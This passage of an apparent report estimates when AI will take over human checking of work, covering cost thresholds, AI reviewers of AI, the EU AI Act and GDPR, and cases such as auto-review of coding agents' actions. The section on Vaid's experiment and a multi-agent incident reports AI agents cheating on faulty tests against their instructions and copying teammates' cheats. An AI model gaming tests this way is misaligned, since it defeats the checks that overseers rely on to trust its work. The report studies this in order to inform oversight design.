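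The forecaster should apply the test after scoring exposure, because it measures delay rather than whether AI can do the work. A connected role can still be automated later. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automating the integral task lowers the cost of every activity that uses it, so the potential saving grows with the number of those activities. When the obstacles disappear, the employer may reorganise many tasks at once.

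Some kinds of dependence speed automation up. This happens when a human check interrupts a chain by falling between two steps that AI already does well. It also happens when tasks share data, as when an office uses reviewers' corrections of AI drafts to train a system that reviews those drafts. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where tasks complement one another, making data from one task more useful for others gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run speed.

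Employers can also face pressure to automate a connected role when it becomes a bottleneck. AT&T pushed ahead with mechanical switching because its networks were outgrowing their switchboards and it expected to run short of suitable operators. The same pressure could arise in review work if AI produces drafts faster than people can check them. A growing backlog of unreviewed work is therefore a sign that an employer may soon find it worthwhile to reorganise everything that depends on the review.

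## What keeps or removes the final human check

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a person always checks the finished output, no matter how many intermediate checks the firm drops. Real organisations can drop the final check too. Whether they do depends on how much an unchecked error would harm them, whether they have enough reviewers, whether another AI system can replace those reviewers, and what the law requires.

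### When dropping the check pays

Let Q be the success probability of the whole output, c the verification cost, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without a check, the firm expects to lose (1 − Q) × L on each output. A check that catches every error costs c. The firm therefore gains by dropping the check when:

(1 − Q) × L < c, which is the same as Q > 1 − c ÷ L

Suppose checking a licence takes $8 of an officer's time and a wrongly issued licence costs the agency $800. L is then 100 times c, so the threshold is 0.99. With a Q of 0.98, the agency would save $8 per licence by not checking but expect to lose $16. With a Q of 0.995, it would still save $8 but expect to lose only $4. The rule leaves out the cost of checking again after a rejection, but including it lowers the threshold only to 0.9899.

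Intermediate checks disappear much sooner than the final one. In the earlier example of drafting, reviewing and finalising a document, the office dropped both intermediate checks once AI succeeded at each step about 64 percent of the time. To drop the final check at a Q of 0.99, AI would have to succeed at each of the three steps about 99.7 percent of the time. AI could therefore do all the steps for a long period while a person reads only the result.

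Firms often don't bear the whole loss. If an agency wrongly licenses an unsafe driver, the people the driver injures bear most of it. The firm compares c only with its own share, which lowers the threshold:

| Share of the loss that the firm bears | Firm drops the check when Q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.50 |

If the agency bears 10 percent of the loss and Q is 0.92, it saves $8 per licence by not checking. Its expected loss is $6.40 per licence, while everyone else's is $57.60. A firm that bears 1 percent or less of the loss never gains by checking, however unreliable its AI is.

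An agency that looks only at the average Q can drop checks worth keeping. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applications are routine, with a Q of 0.995, and 50 are unusual, with a Q of 0.9. The average is just above 0.99, high enough that an agency bearing the whole loss would drop every check. But the expected loss is $4 for a routine application and $80 for an unusual one. Checking only the unusual ones costs the agency about $4,200 in checks and expected losses, compared with $8,000 for checking everything and about $7,800 for checking nothing. If the agency can tell in advance which cases are unusual, the final check is therefore more likely to shrink to a minority of cases than to disappear all at once.

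An office also needs to know Q, which it can learn only by checking outputs. To be 95 percent confident that Q is above 0.99, it would have to check about 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If it then stops checking altogether, it won't notice when Q falls.

### Cheap output, expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that producing work with AI is getting cheaper much faster than verifying it. They model the two costs like this:

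cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the result is known ÷ reviewer's experience

The cost to automate falls whenever computing power or data grows. The cost to verify depends on people's experience, which grows slowly, and on how long an error can stay hidden. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. In the model, whoever approves the investment has to be paid for being responsible all that time, even if reading the proposal took an hour.

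More experienced reviewers don't necessarily make checking cheaper. If a reviewer with four times as much experience as another works four times as fast but earns eight times as much an hour, each check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four zones by whether AI can do them more cheaply than a person and whether the budget for checking them is large enough. The examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from their paper.

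| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": reconciling a ledger | "Runaway risk zone": forecasting a pension fund's returns over 20 years |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": repairing a roof | "Pure tacit zone": rebuilding trust in a divided team |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move up the table from the bottom row. Those in the right-hand column then enter the runaway risk zone, where firms can save money by using AI but can't afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use it anyway. A firm in their model minimises the sum of two costs, its spending on verification and the harm from unverified work that it has to pay for:

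harm paid for = ℓ × (1 − τ) × unverified outputs

Here τ measures how closely the AI does what people intended, and ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of harm. If τ is 0.95, ℓ is $100 and 500 outputs are unverified, the firm pays $2,500, so it would spend up to that much to verify them all. If courts and insurers charge it only $10 per unit, it would spend no more than $250. Spending on verification approaches zero as ℓ does.

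Competition adds to the pressure to skip verification. Buyers often can't tell verified work from unverified work, so the cheaper, unverified kind can drive the other out of the market. Firms also spend less on developing better ways of checking than would be best for all, because rivals can copy their tools and learn from their mistakes. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails to make firms pay for the harm they cause. They expect some firms to respond by selling guaranteed outcomes, with experts deciding which AI work is safe to insure.

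This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how fast either cost is changing. Part of the bottleneck follows from their definitions. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes an automated test, they count it as execution instead of verification. That leaves only the part nobody has yet automated, so verification will always look scarce. They acknowledge that this part can shrink, because experts who correct AI's work also produce the data developers need to automate those corrections, a problem they call the "codifier's curse".

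### How one premise leads to two forecasts

The premise that checking is becoming the expensive part of the work can support opposite forecasts of when AI will take over oversight. If every output needs a human check, cheaper drafts increase the demand for reviewers, who become more valuable and are among the last to be replaced. But if firms can choose whether to use human reviewers, they will want to save on that expense first.

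Under the rule for dropping the check, either forecast can be right, depending on how much an error costs. Suppose a shortage of reviewers raises the cost of a check from $8 to $40. For an agency that loses $800 per error, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so it can stop checking AI with a Q of 0.97. For a hospital that loses $800,000 per error, the threshold is still as high as 0.99995, so it will keep its reviewers and pay them more. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect firms to keep hiring expert reviewers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm, and to do without them where harm is spread thinly or hard to trace.

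A forecaster can't tell whether the final human check will remain just from knowing that verification is scarce. They also need to know who bears the consequences of errors and whether the output can be used without anyone's approval.

### How large is the oversight residual?

In Gan's model, the human labour that a job needs depends on the oversight residual, the share of evaluation that stays human however capable AI becomes:

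execution share × human labour still needed for execution + evaluation share × oversight residual

If AI took over all the execution in a job that is 60 percent evaluation, and people still did half the evaluation (a residual of 0.5), they would keep 30 percent of the original work. With a residual of 0.1, they would keep 6 percent. A forecast for such a job therefore depends heavily on the residual, which nobody has measured.

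Under the rule for dropping the final check, the expected loss approaches zero as Q approaches 1, however large L is, so the fear of errors alone won't preserve a human check forever. A lasting check needs another reason, such as a law that requires a person to decide, an insurer that won't cover decisions made without one, or clients who want a person to answer for the result.

A forecaster could estimate the residual by adding up the hours that such requirements reserve for people and dividing by the total. The licensing officer in the earlier example spends 500 hours a year assessing applications and 200 visiting premises. Suppose the law requires an officer to make the visits in person and to decide every refusal, and refusals take 100 of the 500 hours. The residual is then 300 ÷ 700, or 43 percent. If legislators let applicants send a video instead of receiving a visit, the residual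 falls to 14 percent without any change in AI.

Gan's model uses the same residual for every occupation. Estimating it separately for each job would take more work, but a pharmacist and a proofreader probably have different residuals.

### When there is more work than reviewers can check

A firm may want to keep the final check and still be unable to do it. Gan gives a formula for the share of outputs that get checked:

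share checked = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)

G is the number of outputs, m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, V is the human time available, and κ is the average human time needed per output, including outputs that machines check. The share can't exceed 1.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month. Software can check 20 percent of them, and an officer needs 15 minutes to check each of the other 800, which adds up to 200 hours. So κ, the average officer time needed over all 1,000 applications, is 12 minutes. The officers have only 100 hours, enough for half of the 800, so the office checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent of applications. If AI makes applications easier to write and their number doubles, the officers can check only a quarter of those that need a person, and the share checked falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 percent. The number of unchecked applications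 triples, from 400 to 1,200.

The office can let these applications wait or approve them unchecked. If it approves them, most of its final checks disappear without anyone deciding that AI is reliable enough. The same would happen if the office still received 1,000 applications but each took twice as long to check, for example because AI made weak applications look convincing.

The formula doesn't measure how many unchecked outputs contain errors, or whether reviewers choose the right ones to check. It also treats the number of reviewers as fixed in the short run, which isn't always true. Gan looked at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. Papers under review increased from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but the average number of reviews per paper still rose from about three to about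 four. ICLR managed this partly by requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, starting in 2025.

The reviews changed a little. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale between 2019 and 2026. AI can hardly be the main reason reviewers became less confident, because most of the drop had happened by the 2023 conference, whose papers were due before ChatGPT's release. About half of the papers made claims that someone could in principle have checked by rerunning code, but the conference had reviewers read these papers like any others. A forecast should therefore set m to the share of checks that machines actually do, not the share they could do.

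### Can another AI do the final check?

AI reviewers could raise m at little cost, since more computing power can run more of them. How much safety they add depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the AI they check.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show the value of independent evidence with an example. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 percent. If both flag it from independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's reasoning, the chance stays at 6.5 percent.

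The same arithmetic applies when one AI checks another. Suppose one AI makes an error in 10 percent of the reports it writes, and the AI reviewer misses 5 percent of errors in a test. If the reviewer does equally well on the writer's errors, only 0.5 percent of reports go out with an error. Q is then 0.995, high enough to drop the human check when L is 100 times c. But if both systems misread the same kinds of document, the reviewer might miss half of the writer's errors. Q is then 0.95, and the firm loses five times as much from errors as the human check would have cost. Adding a third AI with the same weakness wouldn't reduce that loss.

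Catalini and colleagues consider shared errors so serious that they call AI-led verification an illusion. They worry that firms will record more and more work as verified while its real quality falls. In their model, AI drifts away from what people want much faster when another AI does the checking. But they assume the size of this effect rather than measuring it, and it probably differs a lot between tasks and between pairs of models. An office can measure it for its own work by testing the AI reviewer on errors the AI writer actually made, since errors planted by staff may be easier to find.

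One recent experiment gives a more favourable picture of AI reviewers, but suggests that cheating can spread between agents even when a reviewer rejects it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it hardly shared the workers' fault, at least for this kind of error. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record went on to cheat, although the record nearly always labelled the teammate's cheat as rejected.

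Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The label came from automated tests, which had missed one agent's cheating and so made it an example for the others. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96 to 68 percent.

These results show that the rule for dropping the check can be too optimistic, because it treats errors as separate events. If each missed error leads to three more, L is four times as large, and the threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.9975. Q can also fall suddenly after the office has measured it. Firms can reduce the risk by not showing agents one another's rejected work and by choosing models carefully. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest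 agents also worked well when no cheat had yet been accepted. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents spread ways of cheating through a message board. It is unclear how strongly the board influenced them, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. A firm that relies on AI agents to check one another should therefore test whether they report cheating as well as whether they recognise it.

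### When a human reviewer makes the result worse

Amin and colleagues show how a person who has the final say could make the result worse. In their model, a person and an AI each have some of the facts relevant to a decision, and the person decides after seeing the AI's recommendation. The overlap is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person wrongly treats the recommendation as independent evidence and so counts the shared facts twice.

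For example, an officer might doubt an application because of an old conviction. The AI also recommends refusal, largely because of the same conviction. The officer takes this as confirmation and becomes too confident.

The table shows who makes the smallest errors on average as the AI improves. An AI quality of 1 means the AI's information is as precise as the person's. The figures assume what everyone knew beforehand is equally precise.

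| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap between the person and the AI is large, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and a strong AI decides better alone than with the person. The overlap may often be large in desk-based checks, because the officer and the AI read the same file. It should be smaller in site visits, where the officer sees things that aren't in the file.

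Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The second condition is essential because a reviewer who allowed correctly for the overlap between what the AI has found and what they already know would always add something to its recommendation, however good it was. Training could therefore delay the point at which AI does better alone, and so could software that separates the AI's findings from the reviewer's existing knowledge. The model hasn't been tested on real reviewers, and it leaves out tiredness and careless review, which could make people less useful than the model implies.

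The result is another reason a firm might drop the final check. If a reviewer makes decisions worse on average, the check has no value even when it costs nothing. The firm might still keep it if the reviewer catches rare but disastrous errors, or if the law requires a person.

### Signatures and examinations

Laws can preserve a final human check long after a firm would gain by dropping it. But some laws require a person to examine the output, while others only require someone to be responsible for it. Forecasters should treat the two differently, because a person can sign a report in seconds without spending the hours it can take to examine it.

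The EU's AI Act is mostly of the second kind. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and monitoring workers' performance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

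Neither article generally requires a person to examine every output. The measures have to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so a lender might be able to comply by having trained staff monitor its credit decisions and step in when something looks wrong. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for police and border control.

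These duties don't yet apply. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. Even a person hired to judge AI's work may not examine it. McClune cites a report that OpenAI contractors who graded its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

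Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. European data protection authorities have said that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so adding a loan officer at the end doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

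Under Article 22's exceptions, an organisation may make a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, so the human check comes afterwards and only on request. An applicant whom the AI wrongly refuses may well ask for one, but an applicant whom it wrongly accepts has no reason to, so a bank or agency that relied on these requests alone would miss its mistakes in applicants' favour.

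In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. By filing it, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule doesn't require a record of the inquiry, so a breach usually comes to light only when the judge or the other side finds an error. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

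Personal liability can give people who sign off on AI work a reason to check it. If checking the citations in a filing costs a lawyer $50 of time and an invented case would cost them $5,000, checking is worthwhile until Q, the probability that the filing contains no invented case, reaches 0.99. If only half of all invented cases are discovered, the threshold falls to 0.98. The standard for a reasonable inquiry could also change as AI becomes more reliable, in which case lawyers would still sign filings but check them less.

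US rules go further for laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer. A qualified physician, normally a pathologist, must confirm abnormal results and sign the report. Someone must also re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners judged normal. No screener may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. In Gan's formula, this sets a minimum for κ when people screen every slide. If the number of smears doubles, a laboratory has to hire more people, let patients wait or persuade regulators to change the rule, because its screeners can't halve the time they spend on each slide.

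## Checking the estimates against jobs and workplaces

If AI takes over oversight last, employment in jobs with a lot of evaluation should have pulled further ahead of employment in other jobs since chatbots came into general use. If AI takes over oversight early, those jobs should have lost ground. Gan's employment data allow a rough test of both forecasts. A more direct test is to look at workplaces where AI has taken over particular checks or created new ones.

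### Employment before and after 2022

Gan compared employment growth in 323 groups of white-collar occupations with each group's execution share, the share of its task content that involves producing work rather than judging it. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew in groups whose execution share was 10 percentage points higher.

| Period | Slower growth per year, in percentage points |
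|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 |

Occupations that involve more evaluation grew faster in every period. The difference in growth was just as large in 2016–2019, before ChatGPT existed, so something other than generative AI must have caused most of it. The faster growth therefore seems to be only weak support for the forecast that oversight will be automated last.

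AI may still have changed the gap since 2022 without the test detecting it. The smallest change Gan could reliably detect is about 0.9 percentage points a year, nearly two-thirds of the latest gap. If AI had widened or narrowed the gap by half a point a year, which is enough to matter for a forecast, the test would probably have missed it.

Most of the gap also lies between broad families of occupations, such as healthcare, management and office support. From 2019 to 2025, occupations with an execution share 10 points higher had about 7 percent less employment growth. When Gan compared occupations only with others in the same family, the difference shrank to about 1.4 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Employment growth can differ between families for reasons unrelated to AI. Healthcare jobs involve a lot of diagnosis, for example, but an ageing population needs more healthcare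 workers whether or not AI can diagnose.

Gan compared the same occupation in different industries to remove the differences between families. Between 2022 and 2025, execution-heavy occupations did worse in sectors where more firms had already used AI in 2017. But the estimate for 2016–2019 was about as large, though less certain, and there was no effect over 2019–2025 as a whole. The sectors that used AI early were mostly the same ones that used cloud computing and specialised software, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of computers in general.

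The figures most favorable to evaluators come from a comparison based on records of Claude use. Gan split 364 white-collar occupations at the median for execution share and at the median for how much people used Claude for their tasks. The table gives the average change in employment from 2022 to 2025.

| | Less AI use | More AI use |
|---|---|---|
| More evaluation | +6.9% | +3.7% |
| More execution | +3.4% | −4.6% |

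Only the occupations with both more execution work and more AI use lost jobs, and they still did worse when Gan compared occupations within the same family. But Gan found no clear evidence that the combination does more harm than the sum of the two separate effects. The AI-use records also start in December 2024, late in the period, so we can't tell from them whether AI use came before the job losses. Evaluation-heavy jobs grew less where people used AI more, although that difference could be due to chance.

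The wage data are also inconclusive. Average pay rose faster in execution-heavy occupations, by about 1 percent over six years for each additional 10 points of execution share. Falling demand for execution should have held wages down. But if the lowest-paid workers left first, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise.

### Why job counts can't show who does the checking

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on employment would not show what share of the work people still check. Suppose ten licensing officers review all 10,000 applications that an office receives each year. AI then makes applications easier to write, so 25,000 arrive, and the office lets AI decide 15,000 of them alone. The office still employs ten officers, and each reviews as many applications as before, but people now review only 40 percent of the total.

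The official figures for compliance officers have the same problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth, but that could happen whether officers review every case, confirm AI verdicts or investigate only complaints. Many of these officers work for governments, so public budgets also affect their number. Cameras and gauges could reduce the number of product inspectors without any progress in the kind of AI that would review a legal memo. The number of office supervisors depends on the number of clerks, so it might fall only because AI had replaced the clerks.

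Job counts also lag behind automation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring, and many of the most valuable uses involved reorganising people's roles. An employer that has stopped hiring reviewers may therefore keep its existing ones for years. Gan's panel can also miss new oversight jobs, because it includes only occupations that the government counted at both the start and the end of a period. Forecasters therefore have to track human checks directly rather than rely on job counts.

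### Approving what coding agents do

The best-documented case is approving the actions of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In the new mode, an AI classifier makes these decisions instead, sorting actions into acceptable and dangerous ones.

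OpenAI made a similar change to its agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. Until then, it needed the user's approval to do anything outside the sandbox, unless the user had switched off the restrictions altogether. A separate AI agent can now approve or refuse these actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

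| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without approval | 9,280 |
| AI reviewer approved | 713 |
| AI reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| AI reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times. In the newer mode, it did so 3 times, a 240-fold reduction that is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction Trębacz and colleagues report overall. By the end of April, the newer mode accounted for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processed within OpenAI.

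People now check only a few exceptions, as the rule for dropping the final check predicts when someone can identify unusual cases in advance. But they see only actions the AI reviewer refused. If it wrongly approved one of the other 713 actions, nobody would check it, much as nobody would see a suspicious transaction that a bank's AI had wrongly dismissed.

The available figures on errors strongly favour AI. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, relays results from Anthropic's announcement that the automatic mode would become the default in Claude Code. Human review caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. If the human figure comes from the trial of 1,053 paid testers that accompanied the announcement, it may understate how carefully engineers protect their own files. A full comparison would also need the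 number of harmless commands that each check blocked.

The human check that AI replaced was already weak. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval drive users to switch off the restrictions, which removes the check altogether. For those users, AI review adds a check. The case is therefore good evidence that a firm may replace a human check once people have stopped doing it properly, though not that AI can replace a careful reviewer.

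Experienced users also check agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. These figures compare different groups of people, though, and those who distrust agents may stop using them well before 750 sessions.

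Approving an agent's command is normally an intermediate check, because someone can still test the finished software. But if the agent asks to delete a database or send confidential files to a stranger, the approval is the last chance to prevent the harm, even if much work remains. A forecaster should therefore classify a check by whether a later one could still undo the error, which isn't always clear from its place in the sequence.

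### The second reader in breast screening

Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which began there in 2021, randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score.

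Kristina Lång and colleagues reported the first results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, covering about 80,000 women. The new procedure cut readings by 44 percent. It detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the standard procedure, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false alarm. The full trial, with about 106,000 women, also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely.

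The first check to be removed was the second human reading of mammograms that the software rated as lower risk. The trial shows that an organisation can remove almost half of its human readings without making the result worse, at least where it tests the new arrangement against the old one. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if AI worked alone. It provides stronger evidence than the software figures because it assigned women to AI screening at random.

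### Reviewing new products at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had human reviewers assess privacy and other risks of new features before launch. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents describing plans to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

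Here AI took over a check that came just before release, so coming late in the sequence didn't protect the check from automation. Meta said its criterion was the level of risk, which fits the rule that dropping the final check depends on how much the firm loses from an undetected error. But Meta may lose much less from a privacy problem than its users do, and the company's definition of "low-risk" determines how many checks disappear. There is no published comparison of errors before and after the change, so the case is evidence of what a firm was willing to automate, but not of how well the automation worked.

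### Checking work that AI has created

In some workplaces, AI has given people more to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff, found that by August agents worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents, or "meta-work", rose from 10 to 22 percent. Agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person.

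Neither figure measures checking alone. An agent may be waiting for an instruction or because its user is in a meeting. Meta-work includes writing specifications for groups of agents and assessing how well agents perform. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that it also includes automating the checks. Employees have set up agents to review other agents' output, and one agent to sort the requests that the others send to people. A rise in meta-work can therefore come before a fall in human checking. The 22 percent is also a share of sessions, not of working hours.

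A better indication of the pressure on reviewers is how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives these estimates from the company's report, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
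| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would read less than a tenth of the output. Engineers must therefore leave most of it unread, as the chain model predicts for intermediate steps, although they may still read all the finished code. A lawyer could in theory read everything, but would have only 14 hours a week left for anything else.

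The unread output has not led to an obvious fall in quality. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and the company deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and the company could reverse only the mistakes it had noticed. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it develops the agents its staff use and has a commercial interest in the agents' success.

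Production work can turn into evaluation, as it did for Anthropic's product designers. They used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. After AI took over the writing in spring 2026, they moved to writing prompts for Claude and tests of its performance. Counting them as designers throughout would hide both the automation of their old work and the evaluation they now do.

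### How ICLR kept up with its submissions

The number of papers under review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose more than twelvefold between 2019 and 2026. The number of reviews grew faster, rising sixteenfold from 4,764 to 75,859. Individual reviews have become shorter since 2022, but because papers received more reviews on average, the review text per paper grew from about 1,200 to 1,700 words over the whole period.

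In November 2025, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written the whole of about 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 conference. If that is right, people wrote about 3.1 reviews per paper, almost the same as in 2019, and AI accounts for nearly all of the increase since then. This is only a rough estimate, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might read a paper carefully before asking AI to write the review.

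It is also unclear whether the reviews are as good as before. The correlation between papers' review scores and their citations was about 0.55 for papers from 2019 to 2023, and about 0.38 for those from 2024 and 2025. The drop could mean that reviewers have become worse at recognising important work, but the newer papers have had little time to collect citations.

ICLR is a good example of new human checking work, whatever caused the increase in papers. AI can't have caused all of the increase, because machine learning was already growing quickly before chatbots. The conference also had an advantage over most organisations because it could require authors to supply reviewers. A licensing office, for example, can't ask applicants to assess one another's applications.

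### Did intermediate checks go first?

In software, AI took over approving individual actions, while people kept deciding what the work was for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, including what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. The agent took about ten actions per instruction. Breast screening dropped a second reading but kept one by a human. At ICLR, AI seems to have written some of the reviews, but people still decide which papers to accept.

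These cases fit the prediction that intermediate checks disappear before final ones, although a second reading is more a duplicate check than an intermediate step. Meta's plan is an exception because it automated the last check on many products. Intermediate checks will therefore probably go first at a given level of risk, but the final check on low-risk work, such as a minor change to an app, may disappear years before an intermediate check in a hospital.

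Low risk alone can't explain the order in which checks were automated, because OpenAI's AI reviewer handles actions outside the sandbox, which are riskier than those inside it. These checks were worth automating because they often interrupted people and delayed the agent. The time and effort spent on checking mattered along with the harm an error could do, as both the chain model and the rule for dropping the final check imply.

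None of the cases shows that a firm removed a human check because it stood between two AI steps. To test that, a researcher would need records of the same process before and after the steps next to the checks were automated, including the time people spent on each check. If the chain model is right, firms should become more likely to remove a human check once AI does the steps on both sides of it, even if AI has not become any better at checking.

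### How well-known cases can mislead

Five cases can't show how common any of this is, particularly since some of them may have become known because of their results. Companies that sell AI tools have more reason to publicize successful replacements of human reviewers than failed ones. Journalists are more likely to report that a famous company has automated its risk reviews than that a thousand others still do them by hand. Both tendencies make the automation of oversight look faster than it is.

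The choice of industry also affects the forecast. Software accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's programming interface, according to The Decoder. Programmers can run automated tests, undo most mistakes and keep a record of every change. A forecaster who applied the pace of change in software to building inspections would probably predict dates that are much too early.

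Other omissions have the opposite effect. When an overworked officer starts approving AI drafts without reading them, nobody announces that a human check has ended. New work checking AI is equally easy to miss if it is spread across many jobs, for example as an hour a week for accountants and nurses. Published cases can therefore understate both the loss of old checks and the growth of new ones.

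A random sample would avoid much of this problem. A forecaster could randomly draw 50 processes from a catalogue such as APQC's before finding out whether any of them use AI, then ask organisations which human checks each process had in 2022 and which it has now. For each check, the forecaster would record whether a person still examines the output, AI does, or nobody does. Processes with no change count as much as the others. If people had stopped doing 12 of 100 intermediate checks and 3 of 100 final ones, the forecaster would have evidence about which checks people stop doing first and how quickly, which a collection of famous examples can't provide.

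## Turning the estimates into dates

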